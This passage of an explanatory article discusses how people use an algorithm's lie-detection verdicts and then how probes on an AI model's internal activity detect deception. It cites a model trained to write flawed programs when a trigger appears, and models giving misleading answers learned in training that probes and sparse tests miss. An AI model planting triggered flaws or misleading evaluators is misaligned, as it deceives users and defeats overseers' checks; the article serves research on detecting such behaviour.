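| Accurate algorithm | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Inaccurate algorithm | 0.54 | 0.57 |

People who saw the accurate algorithm's verdicts did clearly worse than the algorithm alone. For people who saw the inaccurate algorithm's verdicts, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance.

The accurate algorithm probably still helped people a great deal, although they lost part of the available benefit by departing from its advice. With the algorithm, people reached an AUC of 0.76. The experiment had no unaided group, but the average judge's d′ of 0.20 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.56 if the impressions follow the usual bell curves.

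Participants departed from the accurate algorithm's ratings mainly when it rated someone as deceptive. On a 100-point scale, they moved its "deceptive" ratings about 17 points towards "truthful", but its "truthful" ratings only about 3 points towards "deceptive". They may have been reluctant to accuse people, or overconfident. Even those who saw the algorithm with 89% accuracy rated their own performance slightly above the midpoint of a scale comparing it with the algorithm's.

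The researchers also report that people departed further from the algorithm when it was more confident. This may be partly because the slider started in the middle. Someone who ignored the algorithm and never moved the slider would be close to its low-confidence verdicts and far from its confident ones. This does not affect the comparison of 0.76 with 0.90, which concerns how well the ratings separated truths from lies.

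Earlier experiments also found that people can waste good advice or misuse it. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* cites a 2021 study by Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere in which a classifier was 69% accurate alone, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could adjust or overrule its judgments. In a 2024 study by von Schenk and colleagues, people who chose to see an algorithm's verdicts followed its accusations more readily than people who saw them automatically. An organisation that makes such a tool optional might therefore get more accusations than an experiment with compulsory advice suggests.

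This does not mean the machine should decide alone. The fictitious algorithm was much more accurate than the average real classifier, and it could not fail on an unfamiliar subject because the researchers had fixed its accuracy in advance. Half of the statements in the experiment were lies. If only one in twenty were a lie, an algorithm that correctly classified about 89% of both lies and truths would be wrong in about 70% of its accusations. Reluctance to accept accusations lowered accuracy in the experiment, but it could protect many honest people where lies are rare.

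### Looking inside the model

All these classifiers judge what people say. Researchers judging an AI system's statements can also examine the system's internal activity as it writes. A probe is a small classifier that looks for patterns in this activity that go with honesty or deception. In earlier work that Wen and colleagues cite, a probe achieved an AUC of 0.993 at detecting flawed programs from a model that researchers had trained to write them when a particular trigger appeared.

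Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own models and found that it did little better than guessing. They conclude that a method that detects deliberately built deception may miss misleading answers that arise in training. But the models may not have been deceptive. If a model writes a faulty program without any internal sign of the fault, the program is an error, and a probe for dishonesty should not be expected to detect it.

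More testing can expose such an error, whatever the model's internal state. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, while the researchers had an average of 34 for each problem. Programs that passed the evaluators' tests could still fail the researchers' tests.
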